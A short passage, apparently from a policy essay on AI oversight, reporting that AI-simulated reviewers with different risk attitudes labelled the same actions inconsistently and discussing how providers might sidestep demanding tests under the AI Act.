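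This only works where a right answer exists. In Turan's study, three AI-simulated reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules, labelled the same 125 actions. The pragmatic one labelled 87 safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. If people disagree as much, an investigator could judge an attentive reviewer careless merely because the reviewer tolerates more risk. The regulator could leave out the cases on which its own investigators disagree, or have the firm set out in advance which actions it forbids.

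Firms can also avoid a demanding test. Under the AI Act, a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it falls under a listed use. The provider must document that assessment and show it to authorities on request. Existing systems are exempt from the full set of duties until their design changes significantly, so a provider might put off a redesign that would have made errors easier for reviewers to find.
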